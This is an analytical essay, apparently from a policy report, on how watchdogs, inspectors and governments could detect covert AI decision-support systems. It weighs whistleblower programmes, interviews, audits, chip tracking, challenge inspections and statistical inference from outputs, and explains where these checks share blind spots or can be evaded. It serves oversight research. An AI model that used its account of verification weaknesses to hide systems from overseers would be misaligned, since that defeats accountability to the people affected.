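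For people who work on secret systems, legal protection may matter more than money. American intelligence staff can take urgent concerns to an inspector general and, through that office, Congress, but they risk prison if they give classified documents to a journalist. Engineers at AI companies may have signed agreements that forbid them to discuss their work. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a bill that would explicitly protect people who report problems while developing or deploying AI, and says that 22 groups have endorsed it. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). LegisLetter's *S. 1792* shows no progress on the bill since it went to committee that day.

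Baker and colleagues also describe a programme that the operator would have to agree to. The operator would regularly send relevant staff to an office secured by the watchdog. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. There, employees would see what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was accurate. This could work well for decision support, because an analyst might not realise that a system is covert until she sees that the declaration leaves out a tool she uses every day.

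Larger projects have more possible whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the people who built and ran the data centres. A team that adapts a finished model to rank names might have five members.

### Interviews and intelligence gathering

Interviews can expose a covert system even when the people questioned do not intend to reveal it. The 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to question staff at the plants they visit. An investigator looking for covert decision support might ask ten police officers separately how they choose whom to stop. If several mention "the list" and the force has declared no list, the investigator can then ask for it. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to agreed topics to protect unrelated secrets.

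Researchers disagree about lie detectors. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require all their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that these are reliable for screening. He suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues recommend against developing better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Their caution seems right for this kind of search, because a weak test mostly flags honest people when very few of those tested have anything to hide.

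Intelligence agencies can search for covert systems without the operator's consent. Arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 accepted that each side would monitor the other with satellites and other technical means, and forbade interference with them. An informant or an intercepted message could reveal a system that runs on one laptop, which satellites could not detect.

However, an agency has to decide whose messages to read. Scher distinguishes between watching organisations known to be likely offenders and searching for unknown ones. The pool of AI research experts to watch is fairly small, whereas almost any army, police force or benefits office could use decision support. Intelligence gathering also helps governments watch each other much more than it helps citizens watch their own government. A city council has no intelligence service, and the country's intelligence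 agency may itself be hiding the system.

### Purchases, payments and accounts

American banks must report suspicious transactions to the government. Wasil and colleagues describe how one bank's report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. They suggest that financial institutions could also flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware.

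For a small decision-support system, payments for data and staff are probably more revealing than payments for hardware, which might be small. An auditor could list every dataset an agency has bought and ask which declared system uses it. If the agency bought two million people's phone-location records and no declared system uses them, the agency would have to explain the purchase, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a traffic survey. This check requires access to the agency's accounts, which national auditors usually have and journalists usually don't. It would also have missed the software that Palantir provided for free in New Orleans.

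An AI supplier's account records can show what a system is for as well as what it costs. A supplier might notice that an account registered to a parks department is used each week to rank thousands of named people by political activity. Scher points out that cloud companies already offer tools to detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining. With the supplier's help or a court order, an investigator could find a five-person system on the supplier's service as easily as a large one. But the supplier has no such records for a model that runs on the operator's own computers.

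Keeping these records creates a privacy risk, since prompts may contain medical files or legal advice. Baker and colleagues suggest storing the records for only a few days, or keeping only a random sample.

### Tracking chips and watching buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that governments would do better to track AI chips from the factory than to look for secret data centres. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so there are few places where tracking has to start. Secret data centres may be hard to detect, and developers may soon be able to train one model across many sites.

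Inspectors could start now by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. A more technical approach would have each chip exchange signals with servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. Using several servers could narrow the chip's location to a region. The method needs new chips or an added processor, and it works only if each chip can keep a secret key that proves its identity.

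Neither approach would help much with decision support, which may need only a few chips or an ordinary laptop. A more useful precedent may be Blue Lantern, a programme under which American officials check foreign buyers of arms before granting a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Wasil and colleagues propose similar checks for AI hardware, but a government that exports targeting or police software could also ask what the buyer uses it for. This would reveal unapproved uses of the exported software, but not systems that the buyer built.

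Satellite and electricity monitoring have been used to check on activities large enough to see from space or to affect a national total, but most decision-support systems are too small for that. IAEA nuclear inspectors compare satellite images with what governments have told them, and use the images to plan inspections. Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental group, used commercial images to identify new tunnelling at China's Lop Nur nuclear test site. Economists have compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth to see whether officials were exaggerating the growth.

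### The inspections nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the host cannot refuse. To guard against abuse, the treaty allows a three-quarters majority of its executive council to stop a request they consider frivolous. The host can also cover sensitive equipment unrelated to chemical weapons.

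No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018, after a chemical attack in Douma, instead of launching airstrikes. Members have repeatedly told the treaty's enforcement body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to stay prepared for these inspections, and at their third review conference they asked its staff to improve their readiness (OPCW, 2025).

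One likely reason is that a challenge inspection begins with a public accusation. If inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the host can claim innocence. Routine inspections avoid this. New START, for instance, allowed the United States and Russia to each carry out 18 inspections a year without accusing the other. Those inspections covered declared missiles and bombers, but a regulator could use the same principle to search for covert systems, for example by visiting 20 randomly chosen police forces every year.

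Inspectors looking for decision-support systems would need to read files and messages as well as walk through buildings. Scher suggests international search warrants for computers and documents, approved by a judge the host country has agreed to. Such a warrant could uncover a very small system, but a judge would reasonably want to know which office to search and why. The treaty banning nuclear tests, which is not yet in force, would let inspectors search up to 1,000 square kilometres. Searching an area that large makes sense for an underground explosion, but it would not help inspectors find a system running on a laptop.

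### Six layers of checks for large-scale AI

The most detailed plan for combining methods comes from Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts. They propose six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, meaning the use of thousands of chips for several months. Each layer is meant to be able to detect violations on its own.

The first three layers are technical. Security features in AI chips could record traces of what the chips do, to be checked confidentially against what the owner declared. Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work. Sensors such as power meters could estimate how much computing a site has done, while inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to see whether it accounts for the total. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence gathering.

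Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start soon, because they need little new technology. The technical layers need years of work, and it is unclear whether current chips are secure enough to report accurately on their own use. The plan uses satellite images, financial audits and inspections for undeclared sites only as supplements, since a determined state might defeat them.

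The order of usefulness is different for decision support. The technical layers monitor computing on a much larger scale than most covert systems would need, while whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering can work at any scale. Financial audits may also deserve more weight, because a system that uses little hardware can still need a lot of data.

In the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly expect that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, although they cannot do so today. One scheme would use special devices in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust. Software in the trusted centre could check one side's records against the other side's rules without either side seeing the other's secrets.

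Under this scheme, an operator would first commit to a fixed record of everything its models had done, and the inspectors would then choose a random sample to test. This works only in data centres that the operator has declared.

Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI in weapons and other sensitive mobile devices. They rate the chance as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. The main obstacle is political, because almost any detail of a weapon's design could help an enemy counter it. An army can also update the software after an inspection. They do not discuss software that ranks targets, but a targeting assistant on an officer's laptop would present the same difficulties. A national targeting platform in a large data centre should be easier to verify, provided the government has admitted that it exists.

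### Inference from outputs

Language models use some words more often than people do, so researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of documents a machine wrote. Suppose that a certain word appeared in 2% of the sentences in a ministry's letters before chatbots became popular, and appears in 10% of sentences when a model writes similar letters. If the word now appears in 4% of the ministry's sentences, the machine-written share, *a*, is the solution to

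0.04 = 0.10*a* + 0.02(1 − *a*)

which gives 25%. With 10,000 sentences, the margin of error from sampling would be about five percentage points. Researchers can improve the estimate by using many words at once, although people's own writing also changes over time.

The same word is weak evidence about a single letter. It would appear in about 33% of 20-sentence letters written by people and be missing from about 12% of those written by the model. Checking for more words reduces these errors but cannot prove who wrote a particular letter, because some people write like the model. Harack and colleagues note that matching a text to a model would be difficult even with a record of everything that regulated models had produced, since people can edit the text before using it.

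Machine-written text is also weak evidence of decision support. An official might decide a case alone and then ask a chatbot to write the letter, while a system that scores each person from one to ten might produce no text at all.

Patterns in the decisions may be more useful. Suppose benefits offices in 30 towns used to investigate between 2% and 12% of claims from single parents, and in a single month they all moved to between 7% and 8%. A shared scoring model would explain this, but so would a new manual or an order from the head office. A sudden jump in the investigation rate at an arbitrary point, such as a much higher rate for people who have lived at their address for less than 13 months, suggests that officials are following a formula, though it might be a printed checklist rather than software.

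A sudden rise in the number of targets is another clue. An army that starts finding hundreds of times as many, as the Israeli army reportedly did, has almost certainly automated part of the work. An outsider who could count the strikes might suspect this without access to the software, but would also have to rule out a change in the rules on what counts as a target. Even then, the outsider would not know whether the army had told its overseers about the automation.

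Patterns in an agency's decisions can justify further inquiry, but they are weak proof of a covert system. They can help detect even a system that runs on a small computer, provided it affects enough people. Investigators need records of individual decisions, including cases in which officials did nothing, and the agency usually holds those records. None of the systems exposed in New Orleans, Gaza or Xinjiang was first discovered this way.

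### Why adding methods helps less than expected

Search methods can share blind spots, just as repeated audits can. Suppose a watchdog runs a whistleblower programme, interviews staff and audits purchases, and each method has a 30% chance of finding a covert system. If the methods were independent, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 66%.

However, whistleblowing and interviews both depend on staff who are willing to talk or bad at hiding what they know. If staff in half of all units are too loyal or frightened for either method to work, and each method works 60% of the time in the other half, the combined chance of detection falls to about 59%. In the first half it is only 30%, because only the audit can work.

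This affects which method the watchdog should add next. Recruiting informants would raise the overall chance of detection from 59% to only 63%, because it would fail in the same loyal units. Checking suppliers' account records has the same 30% average chance of success but doesn't depend on staff, so it would raise the overall chance to 72%. The six-layer scheme's methods can also fail together when applied to small systems, because the three layers that suit such systems all rely at least partly on people revealing something.

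Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of three independent methods wrongly flags 1% of 20,000 innocent organisations, about 594 of them will be flagged at least once. If the watchdog acts only when two methods agree, that number falls to about six, but the chance of catching a real system falls from 66% to 22%. A sensible compromise is to ask for documents after one flag and seek a search warrant only after two.

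### The dangers of searching

An inspector who enters a military headquarters to look for undeclared software may also see war plans, network weaknesses or the names of informants. Governments have good reason to worry about this, because American officials acknowledged in 1999 that US spies had worked under cover on UN teams inspecting Iraq. A state that remembers this may suspect that a foreign inspector of its targeting software is also a spy.

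Domestic searches endanger privacy. To find one hidden system, a government might collect electricity readings from every building, bank records from every contractor and prompts from every chatbot user. It could then keep the data and reuse it, perhaps in a new decision-support system. Scher warns that search methods without adequate safeguards could lead to political repression, excessive surveillance and the suppression of legitimate research. A government could also use the search for illegal AI as a pretext for searching a newspaper's computers for the names of its sources.

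The methods differ a lot in how much harm they can do. Scher considers whistleblower programmes minimally invasive, since they collect information only from people who choose to give it. Searches of homes and computers need much stronger limits, such as a judge's approval and a warrant that names what inspectors may look for. Baker and colleagues suggest that some technical checks could reveal only whether an operator has complied, and that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action. These limits make searches slower and sometimes less effective, but they also make operators more likely to accept being searched.

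### After a system is found

Finding a covert system does not by itself deter its operator, because a government that expects to be caught but not punished loses only some secrecy. Parshall's rule weighs the chance of being caught against the gain and the penalty, but deterrence depends on the chance of being punished. Suppose a watchdog has a 59% chance of finding a system and can prove its case half the time, and a court or legislature acts on one in four proven cases. The chance of punishment is then about 7%, so the penalty would have to be more than 12 times the gain to deter the operator. If punishment always followed discovery, a penalty of about 0.7 times the gain would be enough.

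A watchdog needs evidence that it can show to whoever must act on it. An intelligence agency may be sure that a foreign army has a hidden targeting system but be unable to say so without exposing an informant. Other governments also have reason to doubt secret evidence, since the United States wrongly told the Security Council in 2003 that Iraq was hiding banned weapons. A whistleblower's document is easier to check, especially if purchase records or messages confirm it. When evidence must stay secret, a judge or a committee with security clearance can examine it, provided they don't belong to the agency under suspicion.

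Much of the evidence will be ambiguous at first, and Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly firm responses. The watchdog would begin by asking for an explanation, as parties to some arms control treaties do through permanent commissions. If the answer was unsatisfactory, it could investigate that site or unit more closely, then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, it could require the operator to switch off some computers while the inquiry continued. Operators of decision-support systems should also have to preserve their logs from the moment they receive the first question, because investigators will need the logs to find out whom the systems affected.

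Someone also needs the power to act on what a search finds, as data protection authorities do. A city council can cut a police budget or ban a type of software, and a court can exclude evidence that officers obtained unlawfully. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can refer a serious case to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Military decision support has no equivalent body, and no treaty requires governments to declare such systems. A government that discovered a rival's hidden targeting software could publish the evidence or impose sanctions, but it might struggle to name a rule that the rival had broken.

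The people a system flagged also need to know about it. If a city shuts down an illegal scoring program without telling them, someone who lost benefits or went to prison because of a score won't know they have a reason to appeal. A law could require the agency to notify them and review each decision without the software. The cost of reopening thousands of cases would also give other agencies a reason to declare their systems.
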